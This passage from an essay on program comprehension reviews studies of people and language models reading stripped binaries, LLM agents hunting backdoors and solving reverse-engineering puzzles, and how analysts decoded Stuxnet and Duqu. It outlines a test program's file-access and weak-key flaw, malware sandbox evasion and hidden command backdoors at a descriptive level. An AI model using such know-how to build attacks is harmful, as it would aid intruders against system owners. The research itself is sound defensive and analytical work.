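Experts were faster partly by definition, because the researchers classed people as experts if they finished both programs within 172 minutes. The other differences are more informative. Experts left more code unread, and could often tell at a glance that a block was irrelevant. They were especially quick with routine code: the median expert spent 4.7 minutes on a function that only checks whether its input is a number, compared with 22.9 minutes for the median novice.

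A block's familiarity mattered more than its length. Of 20 blocks that slowed novices but not experts, 16 had fewer than six instructions, and 13 used uncommon instructions or worked with data structures in memory.

Most of the experts did not begin by surveying the whole program. Only 36% had looked at 70% of the blocks in the first 30% of their session, compared with 69% of novices. This seems to contradict the overview phase that Votipka and colleagues describe, but that overview was mostly a search through lists of text and system calls, which takes little reading of code. The test programs were also small enough to explore without a survey, and the blurred screen made quick glances slower than usual.

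### New names as a record

Fourteen of the 16 people in the interviews renamed variables as they went, 14 took notes, and eight reconstructed data structures. One said a call to 40F880 meant nothing to him, so he renamed the function "read file" once he knew what it did. Another could keep about two operations in his head and wrote down longer sequences.

Renaming a function saves the reader from working it out again. If an analyst renames sub_401136 as count_flood_days, every function that calls it becomes easier to read. Names also serve as records, which analysts need. The experienced reverse engineers interviewed for *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) had trouble keeping track of their hypotheses and organizing their results.

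In the experiment by Mantovani and colleagues, experts added more names and comments than novices, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that names and comments matter more in larger programs, where people forget more between visits.

A language model can now name any function in seconds. The reader then has a name that records a conclusion they didn't reach, and they may not have understood the function at all.

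### An experiment with 48 people

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do for people reading whole programs in *Decompiling the Synergy*. They recruited 24 self-described experts and 24 novices. Each person worked on two stripped programs in IDA Pro and had a language model's help on one of the programs, chosen at random. Participants could read pseudocode but couldn't run the programs. They could right-click to ask the model to summarize a function, identify it, suggest names, look for vulnerabilities or explain a library call. They could also type their own questions.

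The researchers wrote both programs for the experiment. Each has 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of C. RPC is a server that encodes, compresses and encrypts its messages. Secrets is a file manager that encrypts each user's files. Participants had to explain how an intruder could read a protected file.

In Secrets, the solution takes several steps:

1. The command that shows a file doesn't check where the file is, so any user can open one in the administrator's folder.
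2. That folder contains a hash of the administrator's key, a number calculated from the key that can confirm a correct guess.
3. The key depends on only two bytes, so there are just 65,536 possibilities to try.
4. The key whose hash matches decrypts the file.

Two researchers scored each write-up from 0 to 8. They gave one point for each of seven facts, such as the weak key or the name of an algorithm, and one for a completely correct solution. They agreed on 753 of the 768 points. In all, the participants spent 109 hours on the programs, produced 96 write-ups and made 1,517 requests to the models. The most common request was for a summary (625 times).

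These averages combine sessions with and without a model:

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Score, RPC | 5.38 | 3.79 |
| Score, Secrets | 4.21 | 2.46 |
| Minutes, RPC | 65 | 71 |
| Minutes, Secrets | 69 | 70 |

The main measure was the understanding rate, or points scored per minute. Novices' rate was 0.04 without a model and 0.07 with one, an increase of about 98% before rounding (*p* = 0.03). Their rate with a model did not differ significantly from the experts' rate. Experts improved only slightly with a model, and the change was not significant. One expert described the model's summaries as "a hit or miss on usefulness, but low effort to read".

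The paper also gives 0.06 as the novices' rate without a model, which would make the improvement look much smaller, but this figure is probably an average of sessions with and without a model. The average scores printed beside it, 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, match the averages for all sessions in the table above.

The understanding rate depends on speed as well as understanding, so someone who earns two points in 20 minutes has a higher rate than someone who earns six in 75. Participants decided when to stop, so novices could have doubled their rate by understanding more, stopping sooner or both. The experiment detected no difference between novices with a model and experts, but it was too small to show that they were equally good.

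### Known algorithms and custom functions

The models helped more with some kinds of function than with others. Thirteen of the functions implemented known algorithms. Basque and colleagues compared the function names that people and models chose with the original names, and accepted any name with the same meaning, such as handle_connection for handle_request.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
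| 13 known algorithms | 85% correct | 66% correct |
| 37 other functions | 57% correct | 65% correct |

The models were 28 points less accurate on the other functions than on known algorithms, while people were about equally accurate on both.

The researchers call the difference between 85% and 66% statistically significant, but they print *p* = 0.4, far above their threshold of 0.05. This may be a misprint for 0.04, since they also describe the effect size, which, under their method, they do only for significant results. If 0.4 is correct, a difference this large could easily be due to chance. On the other functions, the difference between people and models was not significant (*p* = 0.82).

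An example in the slides by Basque and colleagues shows why models can easily identify known algorithms. In the pseudocode of one decryption function, every variable has a placeholder name, but one line is `v6 = -1640531527 * a1`. Written as an unsigned hexadecimal number, that constant is 9E3779B9, which is part of the published Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA). A person can identify such a constant by searching for it online, as seven of the interview participants did, while a language model can recognize it from training. The model summarized the function as decrypting one 64-bit block using TEA.

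That summary is almost right, but the code selects parts of the key with `(v6 >> 11) & 3`, a step from XTEA, which is a later version of TEA by the same designers and uses the same constant. The researchers also call this cipher TEA. The difference doesn't matter to most readers, but anyone who tried to decrypt the program's messages with standard TEA would get nonsense. A test like the one with Blowfish would reveal the mistake.

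A custom function has no published description to match, and the evidence for its purpose may be in other functions. The right-click requests in this experiment sent the model only the pseudocode of the function on the screen. *BinXSight* (Liu et al., 2026) describes an error this can cause, using a tool that recovers files locked by the WannaRen ransomware. When the model summarized the tool's decryption function in isolation, it mistook the function for an encryption function, and the mistake carried over into the summary of the whole program. When the model could see related functions at the same time, it identified decryption correctly.

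Viewing times followed a similar pattern. Experts' times with and without a model differed significantly on six functions. With a model, they were roughly two and a half times as fast on the four that implement TEA, run-length compression, Base64 decoding and a sorting method. They took at least three times as long on the other two, which were both custom, and revisited one of these, a request handler, up to 14 more times on average.

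These gains and losses could help explain why experts did not improve overall. EURECOM, the French research institute where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary of the study that experts often used the time they saved to study custom code more closely. The models could also have slowed them down with unhelpful answers about that code. Viewing times alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

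### Why a person's own names went with understanding

Basque and colleagues found that people with a language model produced more names, types and comments, with the average rising from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. Participants who wrote more of these themselves scored higher on understanding (*p* = 0.01), but the number written by the model had no significant relation to scores (*p* = 0.34).

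The researchers suggest that choosing a name is part of understanding the code. To rename sub_401136, a reader has to decide what it does, and a name supplied by a model removes the need to decide. If this is right, a tool that names everything automatically could leave its users understanding the code less well.

Understanding could also lead people to write more names, since they generally name a function after they have understood it, as with the function at 40F880. Patience may also lead readers both to write more names and to understand more. But the number of names a model writes depends mainly on how often someone asks, so a reader who is completely lost can request a name for every function.

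The researchers counted a name as a person's own even if the person typed it after reading a model's summary. This happened 154 times, and people who did it more had higher understanding rates (*p* = 0.01). The count doesn't show whether they came to understand the function by judging the summary and putting it in their own words, or typed a name only when the summary already made sense to them. A model probably influenced many of the names counted as people's own.

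The two results also don't prove that the two kinds of name differ. One correlation can be significant while another isn't, even if the true difference between them is small, and the researchers don't report a direct comparison.

An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning readers either to name each function themselves or to receive the names the first group wrote. The DIRTY experiment tested only ready-made labels. The condition in which readers write the names could be modeled on *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), in which programmers answer questions about code they wrote alone, code they produced with a language model and code they have not seen before. They don't know in advance that the study is about understanding, so they have no reason to read the code more closely than usual.

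### Repeated questions and false leads

Basque and colleagues compared the ten participants with the highest understanding rates in their session with a model to the ten with the lowest, to see how people used the models well or badly. Five of the top ten were novices. The two groups did not differ significantly in total requests (29 and 37 on average), but the bottom ten made twice as many requests per function (3.4 against 1.7). Nine of the top ten made all their requests about a function on their first visit to it.

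The researchers conclude that models help most when a reader first sees a function and less after that. However, someone who understands a function immediately has no reason to ask about it again, so repeated requests may result from a reader's difficulty with the function rather than cause it.

Asking a model to find vulnerabilities caused the clearest harm. Three participants wrongly reported that RPC had a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory, after a model suggested it to each of them. They spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved, and according to the slides by Basque and colleagues, all three handed in incorrect solutions early.

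Three such errors in 1,517 responses is a very low rate, but the researchers found them by reading the write-ups, so they would have missed any false suggestion that a participant rejected or didn't mention. The paper reports that 20 of the 96 write-ups contained a misunderstanding, and half of those came from people working without a model. It therefore doesn't support the claim in EURECOM's summary that models led people to pursue false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions.

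### Newer models on the same programs

Participants in this experiment could choose from models that are now old: GPT-4o (the default), GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro. In *Humans vs. Machines* (October 2026), Doria, De Rosa and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine models, most of them newer, which worked alone. Each model could use IDA Pro to read the code but, like the human participants, couldn't run it. Each made five attempts at each program, and GPT-5.1 scored the write-ups on the seven specific facts.

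| | RPC (of 7) | Secrets (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best human participants | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The researchers could rule out that the first three models scored more than one point below the best people. These models took about 11 minutes per program on average, while the people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. The other five models, not shown in the table, scored no higher than 3.6 on either program. The source code of both programs was public before the developers finished training some of the models, so those models may have seen it. The scoring guide and the correct write-ups were not public.

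The three successful models looked at a similar share of the functions as people did, but rarely went back to one they had already viewed. On RPC, 86% of the function views by the typical top participant were repeat views, compared with 8% for the models. People mostly moved between functions that call each other, and the models did this less often. The models could rename functions and add comments, but none of the best attempts did so.

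A model working on a small program can keep everything it has read in its context window, the text it can work with at one time, so it relies less on a written record. Its success without renaming shows that a reader can explain a program well without writing names into it, but not that people can, because their memory is much more limited.

Doria and colleagues also gave the models the original source code in place of pseudocode. The three successful models then looked at fewer functions (65% instead of 89% on RPC, and 33% instead of 73% on Secrets) and understood the programs about equally well. The names, types and cleaner structure in the source mainly reduced how much these models read.

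There is much less evidence about how well people understand a program when they work with a model newer than GPT-4o. In *REx86* (2025), participants in a teaching laboratory used either a small model trained to explain assembly code or the general model it was based on. Those with the specialized model reported understanding individual lines better, but the two groups gave their models similar ratings for explaining what the code was meant to do.

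In *ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment on ordinary source code, programmers had to change an unfamiliar program, some with AI tools and some without. Everyone who understood the program well succeeded, and everyone who understood it poorly failed. Among those with a medium level of understanding, all three without AI failed, but two of the three with AI succeeded. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that AI tools can let people complete a task they only partly understand. This is a serious problem when the goal is to understand a program, though it may be acceptable when the goal is only to change it.

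### Reading a synthesized library

People wrote all the programs in these studies, and a reader of synthesized code would have fewer cues. The library function f17 displays no text, calls no system functions and contains no constants. The reader has only its types, the primitives it uses (such as filter and length) and the tasks whose solutions call it. The primitives are as helpful as system calls because their behavior is documented. The tasks may be the best evidence of the function's purpose, much like the function that prints the number of flood days.

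Experts save time on ordinary programs by skipping error checks and other routine code. They can skip less in a program synthesized by a system that rewards short programs, because such a system leaves out anything the examples don't require. Readers also can't assume they have misread a step because it looks strange. An automated search doesn't follow programmers' conventions, so the strange step may be what the program actually does.

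Experiments are much easier with f17 because it needs no setup. Several of the people interviewed avoided running a program because it would have taken too long to set up. A reader of f17 might reasonably begin with the third phase and test guesses before reading much code.

The distinction between known algorithms and custom functions probably applies to learned libraries too. Many learned library functions are specific to the system's own tasks, and models of the GPT-4o generation were no better than people at naming custom functions. Newer models would probably do better, particularly if they can see the rest of the library.

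In LILO, a language model names every function in the library before anyone reads it. A person who needs to understand the library could instead read the model's summary of each function, run the function on a few inputs and then name it. This would be slower, and its benefit depends on whether naming a function helps people understand it, which the experiment by Basque and colleagues leaves open.

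## How malware analysts infer purpose from a program's effects

In the experiments by Mantovani and colleagues and by Basque and colleagues, participants could read code but not run it. Malware analysts usually do both, and they learn much from the changes a program makes to the computer. Even a function without a name has to use system calls, which are requests to the operating system, to open a file or contact a server, and anyone can look up what each call does.

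*Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues) defines malware analysis as determining whether software is malicious and what it can do. Analysts often know that a program is malicious well before they can explain what it does.

### From triage to close reading

*An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2021) gives the best description of everyday practice, based on interviews in 2020 with 21 professional analysts at 18 companies. The work begins with triage, because analysts receive more samples than they can study. Automated tools calculate each file's hash, a short number that identifies its exact contents, and extract text such as internet addresses. The tools then compare both with records of earlier cases. Analysts may also run a sample briefly and give it lower priority if it behaves like a known family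 of malware. However, 14 of the 21 analysts said that recognizing a variant of known malware was still difficult.

Analysts usually run the sample next in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. Monitoring tools list the processes it starts, the files and system settings it changes, and its network traffic. One analyst also takes a snapshot of the whole machine to see afterward what has changed. Fifteen participants let a sample run for less than five minutes, while four let some samples run for hours.

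Many analysts read code closely only when these steps leave a question open. One participant first runs a sample in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. If nothing happens, he tries a physical computer, in case the malware has detected the simulation, before opening a disassembler. Analysts also use the open question to choose which code to read. For example, if a program should download a second program but doesn't, they look for the condition that triggers the download.

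The reverse engineers whom Votipka and colleagues observed mostly read the program before running it. In the malware study, all five common workflows include running the sample, and several begin by running it.

### What a run can and cannot show

The combined effects of several functions can reveal a purpose that no single function does. If sub_401136 reads the file in which a browser keeps passwords, and another unnamed function sends the same bytes to an unfamiliar server, the two actions together strongly suggest theft. Neither is enough evidence alone, because backup software also reads files and almost every program uses the network.

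An analyst needs to know what normal activity looks like to infer a program's purpose from its effects. "You can't just put it in a sandbox and take all the results," one participant told Yong Wong and colleagues, because much of the recorded activity comes from Windows or from ordinary software such as Adobe's.

A run also shows only what the program did that time, and an empty log may only mean that the setup was wrong. Some malware checks the computer's language or time zone and does nothing outside its target region. A malicious document may need Microsoft Office, and a program that steals certain files needs those files to be on the machine. Analysts therefore add decoy files and a browsing history to the sandbox, and one analyst runs the same sample through connections in different parts of the world.

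### When an analyst knows enough

What an analyst looks for depends on the goal. Yong Wong and colleagues sorted 20 of the participants into three groups:

| Goal | What the analyst extracts | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Block malware that has appeared before | Hashes, internet addresses and domain names | 1 |
| Detect or describe malicious activity, or sort samples into families | Traces on computers and networks, and sometimes the attackers' tools | 12 |
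| Understand how attackers operate across several attacks | All of this, plus their techniques and procedures | 7 |

The goal probably also determines when the analyst stops. The participant in the first row needs an address or a hash to block, and stops once it has been added to the firewall. Another writes reports for clients who want to know whether the malware can record keystrokes or take screenshots, so he has to answer both questions. Three participants in the last group follow malware for months. Some analysts work out how it communicates with the attackers' servers, then write a program that imitates it and collects whatever the servers send.

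One participant sometimes produces an exhaustive analysis for a client, but most of these goals don't require explaining every function. Analysts can leave a function unexplained if it doesn't affect the answer to their question.

### Stuxnet: readable code with an unknown purpose

Sometimes a program's effects are in equipment that the analysts don't have. Stuxnet, a worm that became public in June 2010, spread between Windows computers to reach those used to program Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. It changed a controller's code and hid the change from the operators.

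The security company Symantec (2010) began investigating Stuxnet on July 13. By September its analysts had turned all of the controller code into readable instructions. In *Stuxnet*, a presentation that month, O Murchu (2010) reported that they were still "unsure of real world effects of this code". The instructions sent values to a controller's outputs, and the analysts did not know what was connected to those outputs.

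The main clue was already visible in what Stuxnet did before attacking. It searched the controller's configuration for the hexadecimal numbers 7050 and 9500, and went ahead only if it found at least 33 occurrences in total. In November, after tips from a Dutch expert on the industrial network Profibus, Symantec announced that the target needed frequency converter drives from particular manufacturers. These drives control the speed of motors. According to Symantec's full report, the two numbers appear to be Profibus identification numbers for two drives, one made in Tehran and the other in Finland.

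The rest of the attack then made sense. Stuxnet waits about 13 days while it confirms that the motors are running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then briefly raises the maximum frequency to 1,410 hertz and lets normal operation resume. About 27 days later it sets the frequency to 2 hertz, then 1,064, and the cycle continues. Few machines run at such speeds. Symantec noted that the United States controls exports of some drives that exceed 600 hertz because they can be used to enrich uranium. Nuclear specialists at the Institute for Science and International Security thought Symantec had made a legitimate case that Stuxnet could damage Iranian centrifuges, though they wanted more confirmation of the target.

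Identifying Stuxnet's purpose took four months from the first analysis, and about two of those months came after the code was readable. The names of its code blocks did not help; Symantec found that they did not reflect what the blocks did.

Symantec announced in November that it understood the purpose of all of Stuxnet's code, but its February 2011 report still had gaps. A second attack, aimed at a different controller, relied on a block of data that Stuxnet should have created but couldn't, because a function was missing. Without that block, the analysts could not determine exactly what the attack would do. They noticed that the code was written for six groups of 164 devices, and suggested that these might be centrifuges.

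The worm's purpose later became clear from an older version, which attacked by closing valves. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that this version built the data block from labels that the plant's engineers had given their equipment. A label such as PV-A21-8-160 would mean a valve in module A21, serving centrifuge 160 of group 8. The code accepted modules A21 to A28, and public descriptions of the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz mention A24, A26 and A28. The layout the code was written for, with 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, also matched the plant. The human names that revealed the purpose were those of valves rather than functions in the code. It is still unclear whether the attack worked.

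### Duqu: a known purpose and an unknown language

In October 2011 a laboratory in Budapest alerted Symantec to another piece of malware, Duqu. Chien, OMurchu and Falliere's *W32.Duqu* describes it as nearly identical to Stuxnet but built for espionage instead of sabotage. Closely related code can therefore have a very different purpose.

Analysts at the security company Kaspersky knew what one part of Duqu did but did not recognize its programming language. This part, which they called the Duqu Framework, contacted the attackers' servers, received further programs and ran them. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Duqu Framework*, published by Kaspersky in March 2012, lists the code's oddities. For example, the code consists of objects from 60 classes but stores their tables of functions in places where a C++ compiler would not put them. After what they called countless hours of analysis, the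 analysts said they were "100% confident" that the programmers had not used Microsoft's Visual C++, and asked the public for help identifying the language.

They had an answer in less than two weeks, according to SecurityWeek. Securelist's *The mystery of Duqu Framework solved* credits some of the more than 200 comments and 60 emails from readers. One reader recognized small patterns typical of Microsoft's compiler, such as the register it usually uses for temporary values. Others suggested that the code was plain C written in an object-oriented style. A Kaspersky analyst then wrote C code for one of Duqu's functions and tried different compilers and settings until the result matched the original instructions exactly. The compiler that produced the match was the 2008 version of Microsoft's, which the first article had explicitly ruled out.

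Even an exact match did not show how the source had been written. The analysts thought that the programmers had probably used macros, which generate repetitive code automatically, but copying and pasting by hand would have produced the same binary. They also could not easily explain why the programmers had chosen C over C++. Programmers they consulted suggested a distrust of C++ compilers or a wish to support many kinds of computer. Analysts had been able to read Stuxnet's code before they knew its purpose, whereas they knew the purpose of Duqu's code from the start but could only guess at the programmers' reasons for writing it as they did.

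### Automated verdicts and partial explanations

Language models can now carry out much of this process. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) describes a system that starts with automated triage and then uses the decompilers angr and Ghidra to build a control-flow graph. A language model chooses functions to examine, calls analysis tools and summarizes what it finds. The system records each finding in a log that people can check. A separate tool compares the claims in the final report with this log and with statements from human experts, and the system then classifies the file as malicious or harmless.

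Microsoft tested it on Windows drivers and on nearly 4,000 difficult files that its other automated systems could not classify:

| | Windows drivers | Difficult files |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged files that were malicious (precision) | 98% | 89% |
| Malicious files that the system flagged (recall) | 83% | 26% |
| Harmless files that the system flagged | 2% | 4% |

Project Ire missed about three-quarters of the malware among the difficult files. Its precision also depends on how common malware is. The figures imply that somewhat more than half of the difficult files were malicious. If only one file in a thousand were malicious, the same error rates would produce about 150 false alarms for every correct detection.

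A verdict can be correct even when the explanation is incomplete or partly wrong. In one sample report, Project Ire correctly classified a program as malicious after identifying a function that redirects another process and one that contacts a server, but it could not determine whether some functions that send requests to device drivers were harmful. In another report, it wrongly suggested that a function was a defense against debugging. The checking tool flagged that claim as unsupported, and the verdict was still correct because other functions clearly shut down antivirus programs.

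Microsoft points out that no program can check such a verdict automatically, because many behaviors occur in both malicious and legitimate software. The definition of "malicious" also varies. VirusTotal (2025), which scans files with many antivirus programs, compared their results with those of its own AI tool, Code Insight. Antivirus programs had flagged three files under a policy that covers software signed by unofficial app markets, so the label was correct by that standard.

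In the same comparison, Code Insight identified 164 files as malicious, while the antivirus programs flagged 67. Thirty of the 67 were false alarms by Microsoft's antivirus program, which Microsoft corrected after VirusTotal reported them. Code Insight explains its verdicts instead of only labeling files, which gives reviewers something to check. People who reviewed these cases confirmed that the explanations were accurate.

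### Backdoors in ordinary programs

A backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control, is harder to find when the rest of the program is legitimate. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can find backdoors added to open-source programs such as web servers. The agents used the free tools Ghidra and Radare2, and in most tasks had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor.

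Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the February 2026 results, finding 49% of the backdoors. Models gave false alarms 28% of the time on clean programs. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, lists later entries with fewer false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors with false alarms on 17% of clean programs, and GPT-5.2 Codex, at a high setting, found 46% with no false alarms. But Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, and the benchmark's 33 tasks of all kinds are too few to show that a model is close to that.

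One example shows how an AI agent can use effects as evidence. A web server had a backdoor that ran any command sent in a secret part of a web request. Claude Opus 4.5 searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the system functions that each component imports and noticed that one component uses popen, which runs commands. It traced that call and found the backdoor within five minutes. The function's name also helped. The tool's output showed that it was called li_check_debug_header, and the model remarked that a "debug header" function that runs commands was suspicious.

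The other backdoor was in dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to computers on a network. The backdoor ran any command that arrived in a certain field of a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and saw that it ran a command, but classified it as normal because dnsmasq legitimately runs scripts. It never checked where the command came from. Legitimate scripts and the backdoor use the same system call, so only the source of the command shows whether the owner of the computer or a stranger is in control.

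### Where agents get stuck

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracked nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families through 88 reverse engineering puzzles, in which an agent must recover secret text from a program. It divided the work into eight steps, which can show where an agent went wrong in a way that a verdict or a percentage doesn't. A script checked the mechanical steps, such as running a disassembler, and a language model judged whether the agent had shown understanding. On a sample of 15 runs, the language model's judgments about understanding agreed with a human expert's 88% of the time.

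The puzzles came from two collections. On the harder one, solved and unsolved runs differed mainly in the later steps:

| Step | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Disassembled or decompiled the program | 64% | 82% |
| Understood the relevant control flow | 54% | 54% |
| Recognized the main algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Stated what a correct input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
| Built a program to find the answer | 81% | 54% |

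Agents that failed had usually looked at the code but not understood what it calculated. They tended to repeat commands and reread the same code, while successful agents went on to write a program to find the answer. Solving a puzzle did not prove that an agent fully understood the code, because about half of the successful runs never stated the conditions for a correct input. That share may be somewhat lower in reality, since the judge was usually stricter than the human expert when they disagreed.

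With a larger budget, more rounds or an instruction not to give up, the agents solved only 10% to 15% of the puzzles they had failed, depending on the model. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked ability, not resources. But the increases were modest (from $3 to $5 per puzzle, for example), so the results don't rule out a benefit from much larger ones. Each agent also tried each puzzle only once per setting, so some of the later successes might have occurred on a second attempt under the original settings.

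The same problem affects a test of how much agents rely on names. The researchers renamed puzzles that three models had already solved, without changing the programs. On the harder collection, the models then failed 8% to 30% of the renamed puzzles. Some of those failures could be due to chance, since the researchers did not rerun the unchanged puzzles for comparison.

The nine models do not include the strongest of late 2026. Doria and colleagues found that three newer models explained two stripped programs about as well as the best human participants, so comprehension may already be less of an obstacle. Hu and colleagues reviewed 62 papers and projects on language models for reverse engineering and found no common benchmarks for comparing such results.

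### Code that someone has made hard to read

Malware is often obfuscated, unlike most of the programs in earlier sections. A common method is packing, which encrypts the program and adds a small routine to decrypt it at run time. A disassembler then shows little more than that routine. Analysts can work out the encryption by hand, but one analyst interviewed by Yong Wong and colleagues said, "It's much easier to run it and let it decrypt itself."

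Malware may also look for signs that someone is watching and stay inactive if it finds any. Sixteen of the 21 participants get around such checks, for instance by skipping them in a debugger or removing them from the program. This work can take a long time without revealing anything about the malware's purpose. Seven participants called unpacking time-consuming, and three said it taught them nothing useful.

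It isn't clear how well obfuscation protects programs against language models. Early in 2026 a customer told Quarkslab, a security company, that models had made obfuscation pointless. The company gave agents a series of increasingly well-protected programs and asked them to recover hidden text. It concluded that the customer was neither right nor entirely wrong, and described three ways its own experiment had failed.

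Ordinary program synthesis doesn't deliberately obfuscate its code. The library function f17 is hard to read because the search didn't reward readability, but it isn't encrypted and doesn't check whether it is running in a sandbox. A reader can run it as often as necessary and trust it to behave the same way each time.

A search can still produce code that looks right only under test. In one NetHack translation, for example, Bau found a zombie that vanishes without being killed. But nobody intended to deceive a reader, so the reader can find such a fault by examining the program's internal values or trying a situation the tests left out, without defeating any countermeasures.

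### Functions with no outside effects

A sandbox would record nothing useful about f17, because f17 is a pure function, meaning it only calculates a result from its inputs. A large synthesized library may consist almost entirely of pure functions.

An analyst could instead follow the result through the functions that call f17 until it reaches something with a known meaning. If the count eventually sets off a siren beside a river, the numbers are probably water levels. Symantec interpreted Stuxnet's instructions in the same way once it knew that the outputs led to motors. But f17 may be many calls away from any output, and different programs may use it for different things.

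Machine-generated code often doesn't act on anything outside the program. DreamCoder's list-processing programs, for example, take a list of numbers and return another list or a number, so an analyst can trace their purpose only as far as the examples that define the task, which may have no description.

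## Whether there is intent to recover in programs that no one designed

The main objection to using reverse engineering as a model for synthesized code is that there may be no intent to recover. People wrote the binaries in the earlier sections for some purpose, and in most of the experiments the researchers could check their readings against source code. Nobody planned a synthesized program, and a search kept it because it scored well against a specification, which may be only a list of unexplained examples. If an analyst traces a function such as f17 back to those examples, there may be no further purpose to find.

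Two older arguments imply that intent is hard to recover even from programs that people wrote. Reverse engineers have since recovered a good deal of intent from such programs, so their results can be used to test both arguments.

### Naur: a program's theory lives in its builders

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person with a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece corresponds to, why it is the way it is, and how best to change it when the world changes. According to Naur, this knowledge always goes beyond what the documents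 contain.

Naur's main example is a compiler written by one group of programmers, group A. Another group, group B, wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that ignored facilities already present in the compiler and explained at length in its documentation. Members of group A noticed immediately and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

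For Naur, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. He calls rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible". He must mean that the original theory can't be recovered, because he also says that a revival is at best costly and may produce a theory that differs from the authors' own. A newcomer may still build a different theory that fits the program, even from a stripped binary, which has no documentation at all. Naur advises against trying, because fitting a theory to existing code is slow and frustrating. He would rather have the new team discard the code and solve the problem again.

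### Biggerstaff: concepts need prior knowledge and guesswork

Biggerstaff and colleagues made a weaker claim. They thought readers could find the human concepts in a program, but that no algorithm could get with complete confidence from operations on numbers to a concept like "reserve a seat". A reader has to collect clues until the evidence is strong enough, and has to know the subject beforehand to recognize them.

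Their worked example is a debugger inside a windowing system written in C. Its data includes a table of bytes, a table of addresses with the same dimensions, and a count for each running process. Even a reader who knows nothing about debuggers can tell that these belong together, because they sit in one block of code and have similar names. To stop a program at a chosen instruction, a debugger saves the byte at that address and writes an interrupt instruction over it. When the interrupt occurs, the debugger puts the original byte back. A reader who knows this can also predict that the code will have places to store the bytes and the addresses, functions that save and restore them, and a routine that handles the interrupt.

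The hardware calls that last routine, so it doesn't appear among the functions that the debugger calls. But it has to share data with the rest of the debugger, and in the example the reader can find it by searching for other functions that use the same tables.

Names such as brkpts and set_breaks help a great deal here. Stripping would remove them but not the reader's expectations. The register names in the code point to an Intel processor, whose one-byte breakpoint instruction is CC in hexadecimal. An analyst who saw a function save a byte and write CC in its place could probably guess that it was setting a breakpoint.

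### The record of reverse engineering

Symantec's analysts worked out what Stuxnet did to its target's motors without help from the people who wrote it. In doing so, they showed the first of Naur's three abilities, connecting a program to the world. But they needed to know about Profibus and frequency converters as well as read the code, so their success counts against Naur only if "documentation" includes a reader's knowledge of the world. The case almost exactly fits what Biggerstaff and colleagues said.

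Naur's second ability is explaining why the code is the way it is, and here the evidence supports him. Kaspersky's analysts reproduced one of Duqu's functions instruction for instruction and still had to guess why Duqu's programmers had preferred C to C++. There is little evidence about the third ability, changing a program in keeping with its design. Repair loops change decompiled code until it passes the tests, but passing doesn't show that the changes fit the design, since group B's patches would probably have passed tests too.

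Program size also matters. One of Naur's examples, a system for monitoring factories, had about 200,000 lines. The two stripped programs that recent language models explained as well as the best human participants did each had fewer than 500 lines.

Biggerstaff and colleagues' account holds up better. Their experimental assistant, DM-TAO, used a hand-made network of domain concepts and suggested a concept when enough clues pointed to it. Language models now have far more domain knowledge, and they make the kind of mistake that plausible reasoning would produce. For example, the model that recognized TEA's constant but overlooked the step from XTEA had strong evidence for its slightly wrong conclusion.

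Naur argues that recovering the authors' theory of a program is impossible, but synthesized code has no authors and therefore no such theory to recover. A reader's explanation of f17 can be wrong about what f17 does or why it helped the search, but there is no author's intent for it to get wrong. Readers still need prior knowledge, and may need more of it, because nobody chose the parts of f17 to match a concept that people already had.

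### Purpose as the reason a search kept the code

One reply to the objection is that purpose doesn't require a designer. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. Its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals survive, while the noise made no difference. In the same sense, the purpose of a piece of synthesized code could be whatever it did that led the search to keep it.

In a learned library, this role is something a reader can calculate. LILO's compression tool, Stitch, looks for the function *f* that minimizes

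|*f*| + Σ |π rewritten using *f*|

where the bars stand for length and the sum covers all the solutions π found so far. Counting each name, variable and λ as one symbol, the definition of f17 has nine. To count the items above a number *a* in a list *b*, a solution without f17 needs seven symbols, `(length (filter (λ (> $0 a)) b))`. With f17 it needs three, `(f17 a b)`. Each use saves four symbols, so two uses would not repay the cost of the definition, but three would. If three solutions use f17, its role is to shorten those three, and the reader can look up the tasks they solve.

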